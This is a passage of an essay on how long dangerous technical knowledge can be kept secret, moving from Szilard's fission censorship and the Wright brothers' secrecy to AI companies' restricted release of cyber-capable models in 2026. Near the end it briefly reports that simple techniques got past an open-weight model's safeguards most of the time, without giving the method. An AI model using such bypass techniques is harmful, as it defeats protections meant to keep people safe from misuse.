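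A voluntary pact of this kind fails if even one laboratory refuses, because a single published paper reveals the result to everyone. Suppose ten laboratories can do the experiment and each has a 90% chance of joining and staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The real odds are probably worse, because a laboratory that expects another to refuse has a strong reason to publish first.

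### Censorship through the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, continued. Szilard asked the American government to organise secrecy. The only response he got was in April 1940, when an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

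Szilard was already doing so, though not only for secrecy. In February 1940 he sent *Physical Review* a paper on how a uranium and graphite reactor might work, and asked the editor to delay printing it. He then told the government, through Albert Einstein, that he would publish unless officials took some action on uranium. He was offering silence in return for a state programme. The government's uranium committee met again and asked him to hold the paper back. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis, and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they were established.

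Persuading authors one at a time left gaps. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and the paper described what proved to be the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay it. But on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process. They had not seen its connection with fission, so no appeal to conscience could have stopped them from publishing. Britain protested through its embassy, according to the American Institute of Physics timeline *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*.

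Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, closed this gap by going to the journal editors. Under the plan he proposed that June, journals sent possibly sensitive papers to a committee of the National Research Council, and Breit's subcommittee on uranium advised whether to print them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, calls the arrangement very successful and purely voluntary. It stopped some very important papers. According to a review in *Inference* (2021), the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

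Voluntary secrecy eventually held, but under conditions that Szilard had lacked in 1939. Germany was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, so the committee did not need each laboratory's consent. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. The agreement had to cover only the United States, since the British and French had already stopped publishing. Soviet physicists still noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals, and guessed why.

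### The graphite measurement

The best-known withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low value, which made graphite look promising. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi did not publish.

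In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made the same kind of measurement and found that carbon absorbed far too many neutrons. The German project dropped graphite as a moderator and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that if the American value had been published, the course of the war might conceivably have changed. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, also attributes the German decision to an error by Bothe, who put the distance neutrons travelled through graphite at about 35 centimetres when the correct figure was about 50.

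Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Both sides worked out the capture of neutrons from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume, L measures how far the neutrons travel, and σₛ is how strongly carbon scatters them. Physicists express σₐ and σₛ as areas, in units called barns. Because σₛ is in the denominator, a value that is too low makes the capture look too high. The Americans and the Germans both relied on a figure of about 4 barns, when the correct one is about 4.9.

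| Material | Capture of neutrons, in thousandths of a barn |
|---|---|
| Carbon, as Anderson and Fermi measured it in 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.2 |
| Graphite in the first American reactor, corrected | 4.1 |
| Siemens graphite, as Bothe measured it | 9.2 |
| Siemens graphite, corrected | 7.7 |
| German estimate of the most a reactor could tolerate | 7.8 |

Even after correction, the Siemens graphite was barely below the German limit, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. The cause was boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The distance Bothe measured was about right for the graphite he had, and the longer distance applies to purer graphite. Fermi's value was nearly correct largely by luck, since errors in the experiment hid the effect of impurities. When his colleagues repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

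The American reactor became possible when physicists learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the government ordered a manufacturer to give their graphite top priority. Germany had stopped importing American petroleum coke in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, and was short of coke for making steel. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample contained boron but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon in Germany.

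German physicists would still have learned something useful if the American result had been published in 1940. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3.0 for carbon, so a matching American result would have made Bothe's much higher one look suspicious, and the search for purer graphite might have started earlier. But the Germans would have learned only that graphite could work, and they would still have lacked the material. Withholding the number probably hindered the German project much less than Weart believed.

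### What Szilard's efforts achieved

In 2015 Grace published a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know whether someone had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. According to MIRI's *New report*, Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, the bomb and its possible importance in the war with Germany. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His efforts to stop publication had more effect and encouraged others to keep secrets, until Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. Together, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

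Szilard drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed in August 1939, and Roosevelt responded by setting up the uranium committee. Grace finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the letter affected the date of the bomb at all, since some other part of the government would soon have created a similar committee. He places the turning point in 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The chairman of the American committee did not pass on their report, and a British visitor had to persuade other officials in person, including Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research.

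The spending figures support Wellerstein. The committee first provided $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved a total of about $300,000 for uranium projects, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Bush asked for $400 million in late 1942, and the bomb eventually cost $2 billion.

Szilard had not been sure that the work belonged with the government. In October 1939, just before the committee's first meeting, he asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. Its research director asked about practical applications, Szilard could not say what they would be, and the company offered only to sell him the graphite. By lending it, a private firm could have had an early part in nuclear power.

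### From self-censorship to army secrecy

Wellerstein considers the censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it led to lasting institutions. He describes four overlapping stages between 1939 and 1943. At first individual physicists withheld their own papers, and then the journals screened papers for the whole profession. In June 1940 the uranium committee came under the new National Defense Research Committee, and secrecy became a government responsibility, still under civilian control. When the Army took over bomb production in 1942 and 1943, it introduced military secrecy, including guards and strict compartmentalization of information.

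At each stage the physicists who had asked for secrecy lost some control over it. In the spring of 1940, the chairman of the uranium committee suggested leaving Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own work because the subject was secret. Goldhaber, who had kept Szilard's secret in 1939, continued to study fission in Illinois. Official projects used his results, but he could not see restricted information because he was a foreigner. Szilard had wanted secrecy to keep the bomb from Germany, but according to *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*, Roosevelt's security measures were also directed at Russia, which was about to become an ally.

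The government could keep the secret better than the physicists because it controlled the money, the materials and the jobs, and could punish people who talked. It took on this task because it wanted the weapon. Szilard had also wanted his own side to have the bomb, as long as Germany might build one first. But when he petitioned in 1945 against using it on Japan, physicists could no longer influence the decision by withholding a paper.

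### Bush's argument for international control

The officials in charge did not expect the secret to last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and his colleague James Conant told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, in September 1944 that a free country could not keep it for long. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, gave President Truman the same warning in April 1945, because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the work. The Soviet Union built a bomb four years after the war. In September 1945 Patterson had told Truman, in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, that the best-informed experts thought it would need between four and twenty years to do so without help.

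Bush wrote to Truman late that month and described two paths, one leading to a secret arms race and the other to international collaboration and possibly, in the end, to control of the bomb. He proposed exchanging scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union, arguing that this would not reveal the secret of the bomb, which lay mainly in the details of its construction and manufacture. If the United States tried to keep the science closed, Soviet spies would still learn a good deal from American research, while the Americans would learn little in return. The government also could not hide the science from the Soviet Union without hiding it from most American scientists. Bush dismissed the objection that the country would be giving up a threat useful in negotiations, saying everyone knew it could not use that threat.

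Bush's distinction between the science and the engineering was sound, but the engineering was less secret than he supposed, because Klaus Fuchs had already described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The United States therefore had less to lose by sharing than its leaders believed, which strengthens the case for an agreement. The Soviet Union might still have rejected or broken one, and Bush did not rely on trust alone. According to a photograph caption in the Truman Library, he later warned a Senate committee that it would be disastrous to outlaw the bomb before a strong international agency was operating.

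Support for international control faded as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Early in 1946, while Congress was drafting a law on atomic energy, General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* suggests that without this leak the law might not have created a special category of secret atomic information. Wellerstein points out in *Knowledge and the Bomb* that most of the people who built the wartime secrecy system had believed it would be strictly temporary.

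## What one firm needs to build every application itself

The Manhattan Project could work on a single product behind guarded fences because the government paid all its costs and was its only customer. A private firm with a secret method has to make money from it, whether by selling it, sharing it with partners, or keeping it and building the applications alone.

### The trouble with selling a secret

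The simplest plan, selling the method to whoever can make the best use of it, is hard to carry out. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. If the seller avoids this by describing the invention vaguely, the buyer has to pay without knowing what he will get. Arrow thought buyers might rely on what similar information had been worth in the past, in which case an exceptional invention would sell for an ordinary price.

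Patents ease this disclosure problem, because someone who has seen a patented invention still has to pay to use it. If patent protection were perfect, an inventor who licensed a new product to a competitive industry could earn as much in royalties as a monopolist would in profits, without building anything. But if a firm relies on secrecy instead, its first customer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and end the monopoly.

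Arrow concluded that without legal protection, the original holder of information can keep an effective monopoly on it only by using it themselves. He saw two drawbacks. Society gets less use out of the invention than it could, and the holder may be worse at exploiting it than others. A holder who fears misuse may not mind the first drawback, since some of the lost uses may be harmful. The second applies to both cautious and greedy holders.

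### Who profits from an invention

Inventors often lose most of the profit to latecomers. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece attributed this mainly to how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, staff, data, customers and permits needed to turn the invention into products.

How easy a product is to copy depends on the law and on the technology. Once a product is on sale, trade secrecy usually protects only chemical formulas and industrial processes, such as the recipe for Coca-Cola syrup.

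Complementary assets matter most when they are specialised. Any inventor of a running shoe can find a factory to make it, because all running shoes are made with much the same equipment. But Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, which would have been worth little if the engine had failed. If an invention is easy to copy and a few established companies own the specialised assets it needs, those companies can end up with nearly all the profit.

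Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed extensive training and servicing. EMI could provide neither and was slow to see how much they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, had service networks, and could reverse-engineer EMI's scanner. By 1978 EMI had lost its market lead, and in 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, its losses led to its takeover. New American rules on hospital spending had also shrunk the market in 1977, so EMI's inability to provide training and servicing was not the only cause of its failure.

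A firm whose method is hard to copy has time to build or buy what it lacks. It may even buy some scarce capacity cheaply, before others know that the invention will make it valuable. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, recalls a similar suggestion about Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent his profits on lawsuits against imitators. The suggestion is that Whitney could have foreseen that the gin would make cotton cheaper and cotton land more expensive, and bet on both. Such bets need no factory or licence, but they pay off only once the invention is widely used, so they don't suit an inventor who wants to keep it out of use.

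### One method, many industries

EMI had one product to sell in one industry. A firm whose method has uses in many industries needs separate complementary assets in each. A firm with a secret way of making a very strong, light material might need clinical trials to sell implants, safety certificates to sell aircraft parts, and long-term contracts to supply carmakers. Money can speed up some of this, but a regulator works at its own pace and may want to know how the firm makes the material.

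Teece argues that the more widely a technology applies, the smaller the share of its value its inventor is likely to capture. One reason is that customers know the inventor can't credibly threaten to enter every industry alone, so they offer less for a licence. The British glassmaker Pilkington had strong patents on the float glass process, which had cut production costs by about 75% by 1974. Pilkington was family-owned and could not build plants all over the world, so it licensed the process territory by territory for 6% of revenues. Most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and their customers.

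A firm may also aim at too many industries at once. In 1990 the Californian company Echelon launched a networking technology that could connect the sensors and controllers of almost any automated system, and tried to sell it for buildings, factories, homes, transport and utilities. Tens of millions of devices came to use its standards. But *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Echelon lacked the complementary assets it needed across these industries, captured little of the value, and sold itself for $45 million in 2018.

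Gambardella and colleagues add that designing a technology to work in many settings takes extra effort, and that the result usually fits each setting less well than a specialised design would. A laser that can both drill metal and treat skin, for example, tends to do each job less well than a laser made for only that job. A firm that builds every application itself therefore has to adapt its method repeatedly, and in each industry it may face a specialist whose older technology is good enough.

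Some firms have avoided these problems by licensing the technology widely and almost free. AT&T did this with the transistor, which its laboratory developed, apparently because it bought so much telephone equipment that it would gain from competition among its suppliers. Heavy regulation also limited what AT&T could have earned in other markets. Wide licensing worked for a company that wanted cheap transistors, but it would defeat the purpose of a firm that wanted to control how others used its technology.

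### Ten applications and a two-year lead

A firm may lose its lead before it can build every application itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a secret method has ten worthwhile applications, that each takes a year to build, and that the firm can build two at a time. If rivals arrive after two years, the firm will have finished only four of the ten.

| Applications built at a time | Finished in a two-year lead | Finished in a four-year lead | Lead needed for all ten |
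|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 years |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 years |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 years |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 years |

In practice the firm doesn't know how long its lead will last. If leaks and independent discovery end leads at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, as in the earlier illustration, a firm building two applications at a time has about a 14% chance of finishing all ten before its lead ends, and finishes about 3.5 on average. Building five at a time raises the chance to about 45% and the average to 5.6.

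Leaving six applications unbuilt may matter less if the firm builds the most valuable ones first. If each application is worth half as much as the one before it, the first four hold about 94% of the total value. But the firm has to know which applications are most valuable, and inventors of general technologies often don't. The laser, for example, had no obvious application when it appeared around 1960.

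Ranking the applications by profit is of little help to a firm that wants to prevent harm. If it refuses to build a weapon, whoever comes next can still build it. The firm can try to use its lead to prepare a defence, but this takes up one of the two slots it has for building other applications.

### More staff, partners and licences

Hiring is the obvious way to build faster, and it may endanger secrecy less than one would expect. Suppose each application needs 200 people who know the method. Building two at a time means 400 insiders for five years, while building five at a time means 1,000 insiders for two years. Both add up to 2,000 person-years. At the higher of Grimes's estimated leak rates, which comes from the FBI's forensic scandal, the chance of a leak during the work is about 37% in the first case and 35% in the second. The faster programme is also exposed to independent discovery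 for three fewer years.

The formula leaves out two drawbacks of adding staff. The additional 600 people still know the method after the work is done. The new staff also have to learn the tacit part of the method from the few people who already know it, and those people can't build much while teaching.

Partners bring factories and customers that the firm would otherwise need years to acquire. They may also learn the method, and Teece warns that an innovator can create a better-placed competitor by working with them. The danger is greatest when the partner owns something the firm can't get elsewhere. A partner also has to invest in equipment that will be worthless if the invention fails. It will want evidence before investing, so Arrow's disclosure problem returns. When Apple wanted Canon's help with a laser printer, it overcame Canon's reluctance by committing to buy a certain number of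 the parts. Apple could do this without revealing a secret method, but it took on much of the financial risk.

Licensing a technology normally means handing over the method, but petrochemical firms found a partial way around this. Many of their processes depend on a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. The inventor licenses the plant design and supplies the catalyst, whose useful properties come from its physical structure. A licensee who analyses the catalyst still can't work out how to produce that structure. If the licensee breaks the contract, the inventor can stop deliveries and perhaps force the plant to close.

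This arrangement lets many companies build applications while one firm keeps the critical step, and it gives that firm some control over what the others do. It works only where the method has a critical step that the firm can supply as a finished product and that outsiders can't reproduce. It also relies on the firm noticing what its customers make.

### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright tried to sell an aeroplane without letting the buyer see it fly. On 5 October 1905, while their patent was still pending, they flew 39 kilometres in 38 minutes over a pasture near Dayton, Ohio, and came down only because they ran out of petrol. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905), a letter to an engineer who had long encouraged them, Wilbur wrote that they had never intended to show the machine before they had a definite understanding about its purchase. But friends who had watched some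 of the flights had talked, and on the evening of 5 October a Dayton newspaper reported that the brothers were making sensational flights every day. They soon took the machine apart and did not fly again until the spring of 1908.

The Wright brothers looked for buyers mainly among armies. According to Dayton History Books, they wrote to a British officer, John Capper, in January 1905 that a government that bought their machine and instruction might gain a several-year lead over governments that waited. They offered it to the War Office in London for scouting. A government could pay a large sum at once, and a lead over its enemies was presumably worth more to it than a flight was to any private customer.

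The Wright brothers had to decide whether to sell to one army or to all. In December 1905 Wilbur told Chanute that selling to a single government as a strict secret had some advantages, but that the brothers did not want the moral responsibility of choosing one when they could not know how it would use the invention. He also found it repugnant to hide something of such human interest until it became "stale and useless". Chanute thought an exclusive sale might do more for peace, since otherwise every nation would have a machine (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1906). Neither man had evidence of how armies would behave. The brothers' preference for selling to several governments also suited their business. When the French officer Ferdinand Ferber reported progress with his own aeroplane, Wilbur congratulated him and said it helped the Wrights, because other European governments would now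 have to come to them at once.

The brothers had a sensible answer to the disclosure problem. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, they would make no exhibition flights until a buyer had signed a contract, but the buyer would owe nothing if the machine failed to perform as promised. In December 1905 a French syndicate agreed to pay $200,000 for one aeroplane, which it planned to give to its government, and paid a $5,000 deposit. A French commission came to Dayton the following March and asked for a demonstration, but the brothers provided photographs and meetings with eyewitnesses instead.

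Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* attributes the lack of sales to the fact that no government would pay $100,000 or more for an aeroplane it had never seen fly. This is only part of the explanation, because France and Britain both accepted that the machine worked and still judged that they did not need it yet. The French commission believed the Wrights and recommended the purchase, but France had wanted the aeroplane because of a dispute with Germany over Morocco, and by then the crisis had passed. The government asked for a longer exclusive option and a guaranteed altitude of 600 feet, and the brothers refused. The British attaché who came in August 1906 was also impressed, but he thought the price exorbitant, and Britain decided to spend the money on its own research.

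The American government's behavior fits Arrow's account better. It answered the Wrights' offers as if the brothers were asking for money to develop a flying machine. The War Department had already lost $50,000 on Samuel Langley's machine, which fell into the Potomac River in 1903. It seems to have judged the Wrights by the record of inventors in general.

The brothers could have proved more without revealing how the machine worked. In early 1906 the magazine *Scientific American*, which had questioned their claims, sent questionnaires to seventeen witnesses. Eleven replied, and their answers convinced the editor. Chanute also urged the Wrights to compete for aviation prizes, but they declined. Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed* attributes this to an obsession with secrecy. They stayed secretive even after they received their patent in May 1906, because they expected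 patent lawsuits to be slow and expensive. By the time they flew again, much of the world thought they were frauds.

The Wrights' rivals kept flying or trying to fly. Before the Wrights became secretive, Chanute had described their 1902 glider in print. Robert Esnault-Pelterie built a copy in France in 1904 and reported that it performed as well as the original, according to Dayton History Books. *Navigating the Air*, a survey from the time, names more than a dozen other builders in Europe who had tested full-sized machines or started work on them. In October 1906 Chanute warned the Wrights that the Europeans were catching up, and Wilbur answered that they would not have a practical aeroplane for five years. The timeline *Winter and Spring* records that Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 60 metres near Paris that same month and 220 metres in November.

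*Navigating the Air* judged that Santos-Dumont was then hardly as advanced as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903. The brothers' lead was therefore about three years, and they did not fly for most of that time. In January 1908, little more than a year after Wilbur made his five-year estimate, Henri Farman flew a kilometre in a closed circuit in France.

The Wrights signed their first lasting contracts a few weeks later. The US Army agreed to pay $25,000 for an aeroplane, an eighth of the price the brothers had asked of the French syndicate. A new French syndicate offered them a large payment, shares and royalties for the right to make and sell their aircraft in France. Both contracts required demonstration flights, much as the brothers had offered Britain in 1905.

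Secrecy protected the Wright brothers' method of control and kept imitators away until the patent was in force. When Wilbur flew near Le Mans in the summer of 1908, his turns were far better than any European pilot's. However, the brothers had used the quiet years to build only a few more aircraft and engines, and they had no large factory, trained pilots or satisfied customers. Their lead shrank quickly once they flew in public, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in an aeroplane of his own design. They might have lost control of the invention sooner if they had flown openly from 1905, but a holder who stops using a technology in order to protect it gains nothing from the lead unless the aim is delay.

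### What isolation does to the work

Secrecy also cuts the holder off from people who could point out mistakes. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989), an essay about military technology in peacetime, distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons of prestige, politics or money to defend. Opponents of a cherished error attack it at meetings and in journals in open science, but in a secret project the dispute almost always becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins, even if both sides talk in technical terms.

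Secrecy also holds back new ideas. An inventor whose superiors reject an idea usually has to persuade people outside the organisation first, which secrecy prevents. Researchers who can't publish also depend on pleasing their superiors for promotion. Kantrowitz thought this did little damage to projects that planned a small advance on something familiar, and the most damage to projects that needed real invention, with many false starts to detect and abandon.

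Kantrowitz also expected secret organisations to get worse with time. People learn from their colleagues that they can use secrecy to hide waste and failure without being punished, so the habit spreads. A new organisation staffed in an emergency still has the standards its members brought from open science, which would explain why the secret laboratories of the Second World War did so well. He believed the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered that war with an old, well-developed secrecy system.

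This is plausible, but Kantrowitz gave few examples, and the claim about decay is the weakest part. If decay were inevitable, organisations that have worked in secret for decades should show it. The National Security Agency and the large defence contractors did not obviously do worse work in the 1980s than a generation earlier, though their growing budgets might have hidden a decline, and outsiders can't see most of what they did. Some evidence does support Kantrowitz. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* reports Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's view that secrecy kept the American government from assessing its enemies accurately, as in the Central Intelligence Agency's perceived failure to foresee the Soviet collapse. But such forecasts are hard to get right anyway. The evidence fits a steady harm from secrecy at least as well as a growing one, and a steady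 harm may be worth accepting.

Kantrowitz's main case, cryptography, is ambiguous too. The National Security Agency had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians, because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure and lead to codes that even the agency could not break. Kantrowitz took this as an admission that secret programmes abroad would miss what a small open one would find, and asked whether the same might be true of the American programme. But the agency may have already known about these weaknesses and wanted nobody else to learn of them. In at least one case, it did know first. The agency and IBM knew in the 1970s about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, which academics did not publish until about 1990. In that area, a secret programme had stayed more than a decade ahead of open research, with help from a private company.

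Private firms are a more general counterexample, since they routinely develop products in secret and many of those products are good. A firm that clings to its mistakes loses customers to better-run rivals. Most commercial secrets also last only a few years, until the product goes on sale and buyers complain about its faults.

These safeguards are weaker for a firm that is the only one with an important technology. It has no direct competitor, it intends to keep its method secret as long as it can, and its customers can criticise only the products. Arrow's paper suggests another reason to expect slow progress. A monopolist that earns a profit P from its present product, and would earn P′ from a better one, gains only P′ − P by inventing it. An inventor who licenses the improvement to a competitive industry has no earlier profit to lose and, if the improvement is large enough, can earn all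 of P′. If P is $60 million and P′ is $100 million, the monopolist gains $40 million and the other inventor can gain $100 million. Fear of rivals would push the monopolist to work harder, but that fear weakens as its secret seems safer.

A firm can bring in outside critics under confidentiality agreements, probably more easily than a government agency can get them security clearances. It can also assign a second team to find fault with the first team's work. Both measures increase the number of people who know the method, and the second also takes skilled staff away from building the remaining applications.

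## How long an AI company can keep a capability to itself

The leading AI companies practise single-firm development on a much larger scale than the Wright brothers did, and they sell the results to anyone with an account. In 2026, rivals have usually matched one company's capabilities within weeks or months.

### What a company can hide

An AI company's most valuable secret is its trained weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine a model's answers. Someone who steals them gets the whole capability and needs little tacit knowledge to use it, because the training is already done. By contrast, the Soviet Union still needed years of work after it obtained the plans for the plutonium bomb. Even a large model's weights can also fit on an ordinary external drive. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) puts the large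 Chinese model Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes. Running the model is harder than storing it, since one recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips.

Training methods leak more gradually. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that American companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which the sellers often offer to more buyers at a much lower price some months later. Researchers also share methods in blog posts and at parties. The article calls the combined effect "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader.

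A company can also use a model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Estimates of the American lead over China usually count from public release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to correct for this. Some companies let outsiders look, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did when it invited the nonprofit METR to review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

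What outsiders can learn depends mainly on the form of access.

| Who can use the model | What outsiders can learn | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Whatever the company announces or staff let slip | Change the model or shut it down unseen |
| Chosen users | The model's abilities and its answers | Vet users, monitor them and cut them off |
| Anyone, on the company's servers | The same, on a far larger scale | Filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model |
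| Anyone, with the weights | The whole trained model, to copy and alter | Almost nothing |

The last row describes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing such a model is irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies that nobody monitors.

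### Restricted release in 2026

Restricted release means giving a model only to chosen users, or only with some abilities blocked. Anthropic tried both within a few months.

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them (exploits) without human help. Anthropic did not put the model on sale but gave access to members of a programme, described in its *Project Glasswing*, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which develops competing models. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* counts nearly 50 partners at the start and about 150 more organisations later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers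 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This figure is better evidence of the model's ability than of safer software, because it counts the flaws that were found, not those that were fixed.

Anthropic withheld the model but published a 244-page description of its abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never published one for a model it was not selling. Rivals learned at once that such a model was possible and roughly how good it was. In 1939 Szilard had wanted to keep this kind of information from German physicists.

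On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has some of these safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

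US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks that June, but the company kept the arrangement. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November and also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

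The split lets Anthropic earn money from the model's general skills without giving everyone the dangerous ones. It also changes what the company has to defend, because an outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get access through one of the partners, whereas anyone can buy Fable, which still has the dangerous ability behind a filter.

### How soon others caught up

Another American company was close behind from the start. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. By 23 June, two weeks after Mythos 5 launched, a special version of GPT-5.5 called GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, according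 to the same article.

Open-weight developers took longer. In July, AISI would not predict whether they could repeat the April jump. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before releasing them.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview at building exploits for a part of the Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Results against the newer Mythos 5 were mixed. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at detecting vulnerabilities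 (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at building exploits (54.4% to 78.0%).

In August, an open-weight model roughly matched the restricted capability Anthropic had announced four to five months earlier, in April, though it did not match the June model. The interval is longer if counted from when Anthropic first had the model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

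Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, and it ran the comparison itself. It also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately tested GLM-5.3 and also ranked its cyber abilities first among open-weight models.

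Z.ai matched an ability that hardly anyone outside Anthropic's partners could use. Z.ai said that its model's cyber skills emerged during the later stages of training. This is plausible, because building an exploit is largely programming, and every leading company is trying to make its models better programmers. Even if a company refuses to sell this ability, it can't stop rivals from developing it as they train their models to program.

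### The open-weight lag

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about two to seven months, depending on the test and the starting date.

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, leading open model at its release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, open models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
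| Barry, of the research group Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

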